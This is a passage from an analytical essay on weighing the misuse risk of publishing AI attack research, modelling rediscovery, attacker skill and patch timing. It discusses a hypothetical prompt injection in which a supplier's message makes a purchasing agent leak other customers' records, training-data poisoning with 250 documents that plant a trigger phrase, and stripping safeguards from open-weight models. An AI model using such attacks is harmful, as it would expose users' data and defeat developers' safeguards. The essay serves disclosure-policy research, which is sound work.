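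Neither Tarreau nor Kroah-Hartman gave a duplicate rate, and neither have the companies that run reward programs. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes a surge in reports at HackenProof, Immunefi and HackerOne, including more duplicates, but doesn't give the share that were duplicates at any of them. HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as the previous December.

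Even a careful count for 2026 would be hard to compare with 2017, because vendors now fix some flaws faster. *SoK* found that Chrome took 16 to 26 days to fix reports that named an AI system as the finder, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general. At an r of 0.83, a flaw has a 9.7% chance of a duplicate if it stays open for 45 days and a 4.4% chance if it stays open for 20. The duplicate rate could therefore halve even if r stayed the same.

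Tests that give AI models code with a known flaw avoid this problem. *HoF-Bench* (2026) used flaws that AI systems had already discovered and gave other, less advanced models the files that contained them. The models could rediscover most of the flaws, but no single run came close to finding them all. Four runs of a model found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one run, and splitting the runs among different models found still more. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), models did much worse on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding flaws. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

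Models seem to report familiar flaws consistently and other flaws less consistently, which may explain how both results can be true. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), researchers at the security company Snyk ran the same scan five times with each model. When Snyk's own scanner had also flagged a flaw that a model reported, the flaw appeared in all five runs 85% of the time. Only 14% of the models' other reports appeared in every run, though some of those may have been false alarms.

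An average would hide that difference. If half of flaws had an r of 50 and the other half an r of 0.05, about 52% would have a second finder within a year. That corresponds to a single r of 0.74, which is far too low for the first half and far too high for the second. An author needs to know which kind of flaw she has, and she can get some idea by giving several models the attacker's goal but none of her findings.

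### Attackers do not file reports

All the kernel evidence comes from people who reported what they found to the maintainers. Attackers can use many of the same models, so they probably find some of the same flaws. But an attacker who has one flaw that works has little reason to look for others, while someone who wants credit or a reward gains from every extra flaw. Attackers may also spend longer on a single valuable target than any volunteer would.

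Data on attacks give only indirect evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* covers an analysis by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI help, or 1.3%, roughly the same share as for all flaws. If attackers were using the same tools to find many of the same flaws, one might expect them to have attacked a larger share of these flaws than of others.

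That is weak evidence, because the figure of 14 does not show whether attackers found the flaws themselves or read about them after publication. VulnCheck also counts only attacks that someone noticed, so it misses the most careful users of secret flaws. The figures therefore give no value for r among criminals, and they neither confirm nor rule out the kernel's same-day pace.

### Individual bugs and new ideas

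A kernel bug is a mistake at a particular place in code that anyone can download and scan. An attack paper often reports something more general, such as a way of making AI agents from several vendors misbehave. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. They think many people could rebuild a model from a published paper, but very few outside the research community could have had the original insight.

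Kara Sprague, chief executive of HackerOne, makes a similar distinction between kinds of flaw in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026). She says that AI is good at finding large numbers of familiar bugs but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. She adds that using more models may not add many new ideas if they all learned from similar data. Her company earns its money from human researchers, so she has an interest in saying this, but her claim fits the Snyk results. She declined to predict how long the human advantage would last.

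The purchasing-agent attack falls between the two kinds. Seeing that a message from a supplier could expose another customer's records takes some understanding of how purchasing works. Once a paper has explained the idea, checking a fourth vendor's agent for the same weakness may be routine work for an AI model. So r could be low for the idea but high for each further instance. An author who tested only how quickly models find instances would then expect someone else to think of the idea sooner than is likely.

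The best-known test of whether capable outsiders can rediscover a secret is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967. The laboratory designed nuclear weapons and wanted to know whether another country could do the same without access to secrets. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and allowed them to use only unclassified sources. Two worked at a time, and one was replaced partway through. After about two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

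The experiment shows that a small, well-trained team could work out the knowledge despite secrecy, but it is much weaker evidence about the rate. One success in two and a half years suggests an r of about 0.4 a year for a team like this one, but a single success is compatible with values from roughly 0.01 to 1.5. The physicists also had advantages that an unaided discoverer lacks. They knew that such weapons worked, they had a salary and a clear goal, and laboratory staff told them the calculated results of experiments they proposed.

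Those advantages matter for attack papers because just knowing that something is possible can speed up rediscovery. The teams that replicated GPT-2 had the same help, since OpenAI had announced what the model could do before they began. Their speed is better evidence of how quickly others could fill in the details after a redacted paper than of what would have happened if OpenAI had said nothing. The Livermore team also had to produce only a design on paper. Obtaining the materials and building a weapon would have been a separate obstacle, just as the success probability (S) is separate from knowing the attack.

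### "Another group will publish it soon"

Authors often skip the question of when attackers would find a technique and argue that other researchers would have told them. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. At least one other group will reach the same result.
2. That group will publish it in at least as much detail.
3. It will publish soon, compared with how long attackers would use the technique.
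4. Attackers will gain as much from the later paper, and defenders will be no better prepared for it.
5. The other group's decision does not depend on what this author does.

If all five premises hold, publishing now adds little to misuse. The only evidence authors usually give is that other groups are working on similar problems, which supports the first premise. The kernel reports support it strongly for ordinary bugs, but the people who found them were writing to maintainers, and many may never have meant to publish an attack. The second premise can fail, as it did when Connor Leahy withheld his GPT-2 replica.

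The chance that another team would publish an equivalent paper in time is a product of several chances, so it can be lower than an author expects. The earlier office lock example used invented numbers: 60 break-ins if the full paper is published and owners do nothing, 40 if nothing is published, and 50 if another team publishes a full paper after six months. Suppose there is an 80% chance that another team finds the flaw in time, a 70% chance that it publishes if so, and a 60% chance that its paper is equally detailed. The chance of all three is about 34%. If any other outcome adds no break-ins, the baseline is 43.4 break-ins and the gross uplift is 16.6. Accounting for the other team's possible paper therefore reduces the author's estimate only from 20 to 16.6.

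Authors can replace some of these guesses with evidence. A rival's preprint or conference talk shows how close the rival is, and asking the rival directly may reveal what it plans to release. An author who has reported the purchasing-agent flaw can also ask all three vendors whether anyone else has reported it. If two say yes, someone else has found it, but a no from all three is weaker evidence, since a vendor may keep poor records or decline to discuss other people's reports.

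A high chance of rediscovery is also a reason to fix the flaw faster. Herr and colleagues recommend that, when two flaws are equally severe, vendors first fix the one that more people are likely to find. An estimate also has to count rediscovery by defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe note that large technology companies may be better placed than attackers to find weaknesses in their own platforms. If the company would have found the flaw next month and repaired it quietly, publishing it gives attackers knowledge they might never have had.

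Shevlane and Dafoe reply that authors should ask what rule they want the whole field to follow. For example, three teams might have the same attack and each publish it because they expect the other two to. Each team could truthfully say that its own paper made no difference. But if all three had withheld the attack, attackers would have had to find it themselves, which at RAND's rate could take years.

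One objection to this reply is that an author controls only her own paper, yet under the rule she would have to act as though other authors were following it when she has good reason to think they aren't. She may also count disclosure on a criminal forum in her baseline but must ignore disclosure in a rival laboratory's preprint, although an attacker can learn the technique from either. And it is hard to say who belongs to "the field" when hobbyists and companies that sell attack tools publish too.

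If the author holds back, she may still persuade the second team to do the same. Let q be the chance that her restraint leads to theirs. In the lock example, if the other team would otherwise certainly publish after six months, the gross uplift of her paper is 10 + 10q. This is 10 if she has no influence, 13 if she has a 30% chance of persuading them, and 20 if her influence is complete. Shevlane and Dafoe's question would assign the full 20 to publication. The fifth premise can therefore be expressed as a value of q, which could be well above zero in a small field where the teams know one another.

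Conference organisers are in a different position because they can set one rule for every paper submitted to them. If three teams submit the same attack, the organisers cannot justify accepting each paper on the grounds that the other two would reveal the attack anyway. The right comparison for them is between accepting all three papers and accepting none, adjusted for the chance that the teams publish elsewhere.

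## The skill needed to use a published attack

Learning about a technique early helps attackers only if they can make it work. The chance that they can is the success probability (S), which varies with their skill.

### The Goldilocks zone

People who can apply an idea but could not have discovered it are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. For N attackers who learn a technique from a paper, the number of extra successful attacks is roughly

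N × (1 − f) × S

where f is the share who would have found the technique anyway during the period. The formula assumes that everyone makes one attempt, and that those who would have found the technique would have done just as well without the paper. Experts gain little because f is close to 1, and novices gain little because S is close to 0.

In the earlier example, the purchasing-agent paper equipped 380 more criminals. Suppose 20 of them specialise in attacking AI systems, 60 are competent programmers and 300 are novices. The table uses invented values of S to compare three things the author could release.

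| Group | Would have found it within a year | Extra successes from text alone | Extra successes from text and code | Extra successes from a finished tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 specialists | 75% | 4 (S = 0.8) | 4 (S = 0.8) | 4 (S = 0.8) |
| 60 programmers | 25% | 18 (S = 0.4) | 36 (S = 0.8) | 36 (S = 0.8) |
| 300 novices | 0% | 3 (S = 0.01) | 30 (S = 0.1) | 180 (S = 0.6) |
| All 380 | – | 25 | 70 | 220 |

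Programmers account for most of the extra successes when the author releases only text. Releasing a finished tool multiplies the total almost ninefold, and nearly all of that increase comes from novices.

One of the two limiting cases Shevlane and Dafoe describe is the "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge. No attacker would have found it, so f is 0 for everyone. The specialists' extra successes from text alone then rise from 4 to 16, and the programmers' from 18 to 24. An author with an unusually original idea should therefore expect it to help even very capable attackers, whom she might otherwise have left out of the estimate.

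The other case is named after "script kiddies", slang for novices who run attack software that other people wrote. Applying the knowledge in this case takes almost no skill, so the zone extends down to the least skilled people. The finished tool in the table comes close to this case.

One publication can contain several kinds of knowledge, each of which helps different people. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong scientific insight matters most to capable people who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less capable people, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. A trained model's weights help people who cannot afford to train one. Withholding the purchasing-agent paper's code would therefore not stop specialists.

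Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a paper without practical tools often prompts others to make the technique easier to apply. If there is a 10% chance that someone soon turns the text into a finished tool, the expected number of extra successes from releasing text alone rises from 25 to about 45. These figures don't account for how much harm each success does, and a specialist may steal far more records than a novice. Studies of software flaws have measured whether attacks increase after researchers release exploit code.

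### Skills that are hard to write down

A reader can understand every sentence of a paper and still fail to reproduce its results. Sociologists attribute much of this to missing tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi describe tacit knowledge as embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. They argue that nuclear weapons depend on it so heavily that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to do something close to reinventing them.

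The newspaper summary *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the Soviet Union as an example of how long copying a known design can take. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. They also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the four years overstate the delay caused by a lack of skill.

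In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis also describes the Livermore laboratory, whose first two weapons tests failed even though its staff had all the written knowledge of the older laboratory at Los Alamos. But the staff were also trying new designs and materials, which would have made failure more likely for anyone.

A comparison from biology comes closer to isolating skill. In *Restricted science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) interviewed researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute who had made a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. One of them described sitting beside the team's expert as she transplanted DNA, using the same reagents and copying her movements. She got 2,000 successful colonies, and he got 20. This is one person's recollection, but practice was almost the only difference between the two.

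The published article on the cell spent only two sentences on the team's difficulties with transplantation, although attempts had failed for two years and the scientist responsible had considered giving up. In 2011 the NSABB asked two teams to remove methods from their papers on H5N1 influenza, a request it reversed six months later. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye criticise the board for interviewing the lead authors but not the people who did the laboratory work. An author estimating S for an attack paper can avoid that mistake by asking whoever ran the experiments how many attempts failed and what finally worked.

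A lack of tacit knowledge usually delays a project without stopping it. Dennis expects a weapons programme without it to fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. S therefore depends on the period the estimate covers, and could be near zero over one year but substantial over ten. S also depends on how good the result has to be. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. A criminal may settle for an attack that works one time in twenty.

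Equipment can also replace skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only for technicians with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it, and users only need to learn how to operate the machine. An estimate of S made when a technique is new may soon be too low.

These cases carry over only partly to attacks on AI systems. People can copy text and code exactly, and running them takes no manual skill. A failed attempt may take an attacker a few seconds, and he may see at once that it failed. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, lists further obstacles for weapons programmes, such as poor management and the secrecy that keeps members from sharing what they know, but a criminal working alone on a laptop avoids most of these.

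Machine learning papers still leave out a good deal that readers need. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long replication effort by Raff, an experienced researcher, who worked without the original authors' code. He reproduced 162 of 255 papers and failed on the rest, more than a third.

### Access, money and motive

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a language model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. Access may matter more than knowledge for this type of attack. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier studies had assumed that attackers must control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean a huge number of documents.

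The researchers trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase, but 100 did not do so reliably. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and they could test for it without more training. They left open whether the finding holds for larger models or more damaging behaviour.

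In its post on the research, Anthropic accepted that publishing might encourage attacks but judged that the benefits were greater. Its main argument was that attackers already struggled to get material they controlled into a training set, and knowing how many documents they needed would not solve that. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make the page longer. The attack would also have to survive the model's later training and any defences.

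The other reasons were about defenders. Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. It also worried that companies would not prepare for an attack they thought impossible.

Elsewhere, the same post calls the vulnerability "far more accessible to potential attackers", since writing 250 documents is trivial compared with writing millions. Both statements can be true, because the finding doesn't help anyone get documents into a training set, but people who had thought the attack hopeless might now try it. Suppose 1,000 people have considered poisoning a model, 2% of them could get their pages into the data, and the paper raises the share willing to try from 10% to 30%. That adds four capable attackers (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2). Limited access means the total can't exceed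 20, but the paper still increases it.

Anthropic opens its post by observing that anyone can put content online that might end up in training data. Attackers may not be certain that a company will include their pages, but someone who can cheaply publish many pages may not need to be. The argument about access is plausible, but its strength depends on how many attackers have access. Anthropic gave no estimate of that number, and nobody else has published one.

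Access, money and motive also limit other attacks. To use the purchasing-agent paper, a criminal might need a supplier account, which could mean passing identity checks and paying a fee. He would then have to find a buyer for the records. If only a third of the programmers could open an account, and half of those could sell what they stole, their 18 extra successes from the text would fall to three. An author will miss this if she estimates S from technical skill alone or tests the attack using an account the vendor gave her.

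### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on how outside help affects novices' success in a laboratory, though the help tested was AI models rather than a paper. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, both with internet access. One group of 76 had AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, where they attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but did not explain how to reach them.

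The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with AI help making novices more than twice as likely to succeed, or much less likely. If the true rate without AI were 6.6%, the interval would correspond to a rate with AI of 1.6% to 17%.

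The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Partial progress gave the researchers more data. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

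Hong and colleagues conclude that the average benefit was probably modest and that increases above 2.6-fold are unlikely. This conclusion is reasonable for novices using mid-2025 models after four hours of training. It may not hold for later models or more experienced users, and they warn against treating the result as a worst case. A 2.6-fold increase would matter a great deal for a misuse that could kill many people, even if few attackers succeeded.

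The internet group's results are evidence about S for published knowledge. Its 76 members could read papers, textbooks and protocols and watch demonstrations, and they had a laboratory, which an attacker would have to build. Five completed the core tasks, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 15% for the completion rate. This supports the sociologists' doubts about how far published methods take an untrained reader. However, more than half of the group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video may convey some of the skill that written methods leave out.

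### Testing a paper in the same way

The same design could measure how much one paper helps. For the purchasing-agent paper, researchers would build a test agent that holds invented customer records and isn't connected to any real business. They would recruit novices and programmers separately, because the paper could help the two groups by very different amounts. They would give the paper to a randomly chosen half of each group, and give everyone the same goal, time limit, internet access and AI tools. A judge who doesn't know who had the paper would check whether each participant extracted any records.

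The success rate without the paper estimates how often someone would find the attack and make it work in that time. Subtracting it from the rate with the paper gives the extra success per reader, which combines S with the chance of finding the attack independently. To estimate the number of extra attacks, the author would still have to multiply this difference by the number of attackers who would read the paper. Other groups could receive a redacted version or the code to show how much each form of release adds. As in the laboratory trial, recording which intermediate steps participants completed would help if few of them finished.

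A trial of this kind needs few participants if the effect is large. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 50%, researchers would need about 15 people in each group. They would need about 140 per group to detect an increase from 5% to 15%. Neither this kind of trial nor a blind search can detect very small effects.

Researchers have seldom run trials like this. In *Dual-Use Research and the Myth of Easy Replication* (2013), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote that "little effort has been made" to find out whether publications help untrained people replicate research. Hong and colleagues found few earlier hands-on studies of AI help in biology, all of them small or short. The Nth Country Experiment tested what people could do with open sources, but it had no comparison group.

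Cost is one reason. Hong's participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total, over an average of 37 sessions each. A software trial would be cheaper, but 280 people working for two days at $50 an hour would still cost about $224,000. The author would also have to raise that money before publication, and the result might give her a reason not to publish.

A trial before publication also risks a leak, because everyone who receives the paper learns the attack. If each of 140 readers had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one leak. Running the trial after publication avoids that risk, provided the researchers can keep the paper from the comparison group, but the results come too late to inform the author's decision to publish. An ethics board may also object to teaching volunteers an attack that works on real products. Using a weaker attack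 would ease that concern but make the results less relevant to real systems. Volunteers also have less reason to persist than criminals do.

### AI systems that implement papers

AI agents can now do some of the work of putting a paper to use, and they have improved quickly. In April 2025, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent earned an average score of 21.0%, and researchers with doctoral training did better on a subset of the papers. Agents score much higher when they also get the original working code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which provides such code, the best agent scored 21% in 2024, while one using a late-2025 model scored 78%.

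CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to run. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, using whatever their authors had released. The best agent reproduced the main result of 41% of the papers with code, data and weights all available. The best rate was 27% for papers where the agent had to train the model, and 15% where it also had to write the code.

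The drop from 41% to 15% suggests that withholding code still makes a paper harder to use, but it doesn't isolate that effect. The papers released without code differ from those released with it, and some of their methods may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. Only 33 papers had no code, so the 95% interval around 15% runs from about 5% to 32%.

A determined attacker might do better than these figures suggest. None of the four agents used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, each agent tried each paper once, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time. Three of the models were open-weight, and the researchers ran them on their own machines, as a criminal might if he expected a commercial service to refuse him or keep records. The largest computing allowance for any paper would have cost only $192 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed for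 a high-end AI processor.

Developers can also train an agent to supply some of what papers omit. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to recreate a results figure from a paper with that figure removed. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.5. On papers from fields outside its training, Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 alone on 60% of tasks. An AI judge awarded partial credit, often for scaled-down experiments, so the scores are not success rates. But they suggest that judgement about underspecified methods can be built into a tool, much as the skill of PCR was built into a machine.

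Attack papers may be easier or harder to reproduce than the average paper in these tests. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports that a system built to reproduce published attacks on chatbots did so almost perfectly, but that general-purpose agents often fail. On attacks that need physical work, a podcast summary from George Mason University (2024) reports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that AI does not overcome the skill barrier to biological weapons, because new tools demand new expertise. The models often gave Hong's participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice could not easily spot the errors.

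For software attacks, better agents raise S for people who could not have built the attack themselves, which widens the Goldilocks zone at the bottom. Agents can also help attackers find the attack without the paper, which raises f and narrows the zone at the top. Suppose agents raise S with text alone from 0.01 to 0.15 for the 300 novices and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the 60 programmers, and leave it at 0.8 for the 20 specialists. If f stayed the same, the paper would lead to 85 extra successes instead of 25. If f also rose, to the same value for every group, it would have to exceed 77% before the paper added fewer successes than it did without agents. The paper would then add less only because attackers were doing much more harm without it.

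Which effect is larger probably depends on the kind of attack. For ordinary software bugs, the Linux kernel reports suggest that AI tools have already raised f a lot. For a new idea, agents may be able to follow a description well before they can think of the idea themselves, and during that period a paper without code would help many more people than it used to. The replication tests don't settle this, because they all gave the agents the paper and had no comparison group without it.

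An author can run that comparison herself with AI agents instead of volunteers. She would give an agent the goal and the test system many times, including the paper in half of the runs. Running an open-weight model on her own computers would keep the attack private. The result would apply only to that model, and she would need to repeat the test as better models appeared. But the test would measure both the help to novices and the rise in the baseline.

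## How long a published attack keeps working

An attacker who can carry out an attack benefits only while it still works on someone. The working life of an attack is the time from publication until most of its targets are protected. First, someone has to find a fix, the vendor has to release it, and whoever runs the vulnerable system has to install it. The mitigation rate (m) combines all three stages into one number, so it can obscure which stage is slow.

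Suppose a fix is ready on publication day and owners install it at a constant rate. The share of targets still open after t years is e^(−mt), and owners have protected half of them after 0.69/m years. An attacker who would otherwise have found the technique at rate r then gains, over T years, the equivalent of

(1 − e^(−(r + m)T)) / (r + m)

years of attacking a full set of targets. If m is zero, this is the earlier formula for extra time with a technique.

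Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that they took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were known to use, according to the news site CyberScoop. That corresponds to an m of about 5.9 a year. In the purchasing-agent example, the 380 extra criminals gained 354 attacker-years in the first year at an r of 0.145. If customers patched at the pace Verizon found, the gain would be 63 attacker-years. All of the 2017 estimates of r would then give a gain between 62 and 64, so the choice among them would hardly matter.

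But a constant rate overstates how quickly defenders fix flaws. At 5.9 a year, fewer than 1% of targets would still be open after a year, yet the organisations Verizon studied had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. The median may mainly describe the flaws that organisations did fix. An attack can keep working against the rest for years.

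### Software, locks and habits

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, whether a weakness gets fixed depends on whether an effective solution exists and how hard that solution is to spread. Software weaknesses usually have effective solutions that are easy to spread, since vendors can often send out a complete fix over the internet.

Owners can replace master-key locks, but only by hand, one building at a time. Some physical weaknesses have no good solution. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, airports and oil facilities had no cheap defence against drones, which can approach many points by many routes.

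Weaknesses in social practices can be harder still to fix. In one fraud, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Companies could require staff to call back before making a payment, but every company would have to adopt that rule and every employee would have to follow it. Software that detects synthetic voices might require someone to monitor calls, and it would flag some genuine callers. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. Warning the public also does harm if people respond by distrusting true information.

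This difficulty is the main reason Shevlane and Dafoe have doubts about publishing AI research, but they were thinking mainly of AI as the attacker's tool. When an AI system is the target, as in the purchasing-agent paper, the weakness may be more like an ordinary software flaw, and how long it lasts depends on who can fix it.

### Who can fix an AI system

A vendor that runs an AI agent on its own servers can fix a flaw for all customers at once. Customers do not have to install the fix, so a published attack keeps working for about as long as the vendor takes to find and test one. Outsiders may not be able to tell when the flaw has been fixed. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which describes research by Google's threat analysts, notes that cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI without requesting an entry in the public register.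 An author would have to retest the attack to know whether it still worked.

A vendor can't fix a flaw centrally when customers run the software themselves. Google's analysts counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, and half of that year's disclosures affected frameworks for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. A business that has installed such a framework has to update its own copy. Suppose each of the three purchasing-agent vendors has a third of the customers. Two of them fix the flaw on their servers by day 30. The third releases a patch that day, and half of its customers install it within 43 days, so a sixth of all customers are still exposed on day 73.

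Some weaknesses are common to many models. If purchasing agents leak records because language models tend to follow instructions in any text they read, including a supplier's message, no vendor can remove the cause with a small change to its code. Vendors can block the paper's wording, but attackers can reword the attack. The published example may stop working within days while the method behind it works for years, so an author has to decide which one to estimate. Vendors can still limit the damage, for instance by giving the agent access to only one customer's records at a time.

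A released model is different again, because nobody can recall the copies. If a paper shows how to remove the safeguards from a model whose weights anyone can download, the developer can publish a safer version, but the attacker would have to choose to install it. For that use of that model, m is close to zero. The attack loses its value only when the model becomes obsolete or defenders find another way to stop the misuse. The same model inside a company's product is easier to protect, since the company wants the fix and can replace its own copy.

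### When publication causes the fix

A paper can speed up the repair of the flaw it describes, so the mitigation rate, m, can be higher with the paper than in the baseline without it. An estimate that uses the baseline m for both cases gives only the gross uplift, because it leaves out the misuse that faster repair prevents.

Let A be the number of attackers who have the technique without the paper and G the number the paper adds. L₀ is the average time a target stays open in the baseline, and L₁ the average time with the paper. If all attackers do equal damage, publication reduces the total harm when

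(A + G) × L₁ < A × L₀

Publication therefore reduces misuse only if it shortens the time a target stays open by a larger factor than it increases the number of attackers. In the purchasing-agent example, 50 criminals could already use the technique and the paper adds 380, making 8.6 times as many. If the flaw would otherwise have stayed open for two years, the paper must cut that to less than 85 days. If 800 of the 1,000 criminals had already had the technique, the paper would have added only 80, and cutting the time to less than 664 days would have been enough. Publication is easier to justify when more criminals already have the technique, because the paper teaches fewer new attackers and a faster fix stops more existing ones.

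The result also depends on the baseline, as these invented figures show.

| Course of events | Attackers with the technique | Days a target stays open | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50 | 730 | 36,500 |
| Private report to vendors, no paper | 50 | 90 | 4,500 |
| Full paper without warning | 430 | 60 | 25,800 |

Publishing the paper without warning results in 10,700 fewer attacker-days than saying nothing, but 21,300 more than reporting privately to the vendors. If an author could have told the vendors privately, showing that publishing without warning was better than saying nothing is not enough to justify it.

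To claim a negative net uplift, an author needs evidence that attackers already had the technique, that a private report had failed or would fail, and that the paper would lead to an earlier fix that owners would install. The effect on timing is the hardest to establish, because a vendor that releases a patch a week after publication may have planned to do so anyway. The author can reduce this doubt by asking the vendor for its repair date before mentioning her own plans, or by comparing repair times for similar flaws with and without publicity.

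Vendors often fix a flaw because they expect it to be published. A deadline can speed up repair before attackers learn anything about the flaw, but only if vendors expect the researcher to enforce the deadline. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, criticises Anthropic for not doing so. He counted more than 150 flaws found by Claude models that had passed the deadline in the company's own disclosure policy, and complained that it had published no new disclosures since launching its public ledger. He doesn't establish whether vendors repaired those flaws more slowly as a result.

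### Anand's case against the 90-day delay

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, popularised the 90-day delay. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* sets out four assumptions behind the delay, which Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argued in May 2026 no longer hold:

1. The person who found the flaw is probably the only one who has.
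2. Anyone else who finds it will take a while.
3. The vendor has a comfortable head start in writing a patch.
4. Once the patch is out, attackers need days or weeks to turn it into a working exploit.

Attackers can learn from a patch by comparing the old code with the new to see what changed. Anand did this after the developers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, released several security fixes. Using a language model for much of the work, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes.

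Anand's other examples concern flaws that had not yet been patched. In April he reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online store without paying, and learned that ten people had already reported it in the previous six weeks. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days. Within hours, before any distributor had a patch, other people independently found and published the same class of flaw, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Anand wants vendors to treat critical flaws as emergencies, researchers to press for shorter deadlines, and administrators to install patches immediately.

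The Linux kernel's duplicate reports support Anand's doubts about the first two assumptions, which are about rediscovery. At an r of 0.83, the upper estimate for Chrome, someone else has an 18.5% chance of finding the flaw within 90 days and a 1.6% chance within a week. At an r of 50, the chance within a week is 62%, so even a one-week embargo would often fail.

A shorter deadline does not necessarily make the vendor faster, though. If writing the patch takes 60 days and the researcher publishes after seven, every attacker who reads the paper has 53 days before any customer can install a fix. Anand's examples are a good reason for vendors to hurry, but they justify earlier publication only where many attackers already know about the flaw or the deadline speeds up the repair.

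The React test is relevant to the period after the 90 days. Anand is an experienced researcher, he picked the example himself, and he ran the exploit only against a test application on his own machine. The exploit could knock the application offline but not take control of it. One success shows that the work can take half an hour, but not how often it does or how long a criminal would take to notice the patch and use it. If attackers can generally work from patches this quickly, a paper published after the patch adds less than it used to, because capable attackers can already get much of what they need from the patch.

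### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Companies that track attacks publish several averages for the time from disclosure to exploitation, and these differ by months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Google's mean, for which a negative number indicates attacks before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier years of the same series. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses the time until a flaw enters the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Garrity includes every flaw that VulnCheck newly confirmed as exploited, however old. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) cites the Zero Day Clock, an online dashboard that estimates the average time from public disclosure to a confirmed attack.

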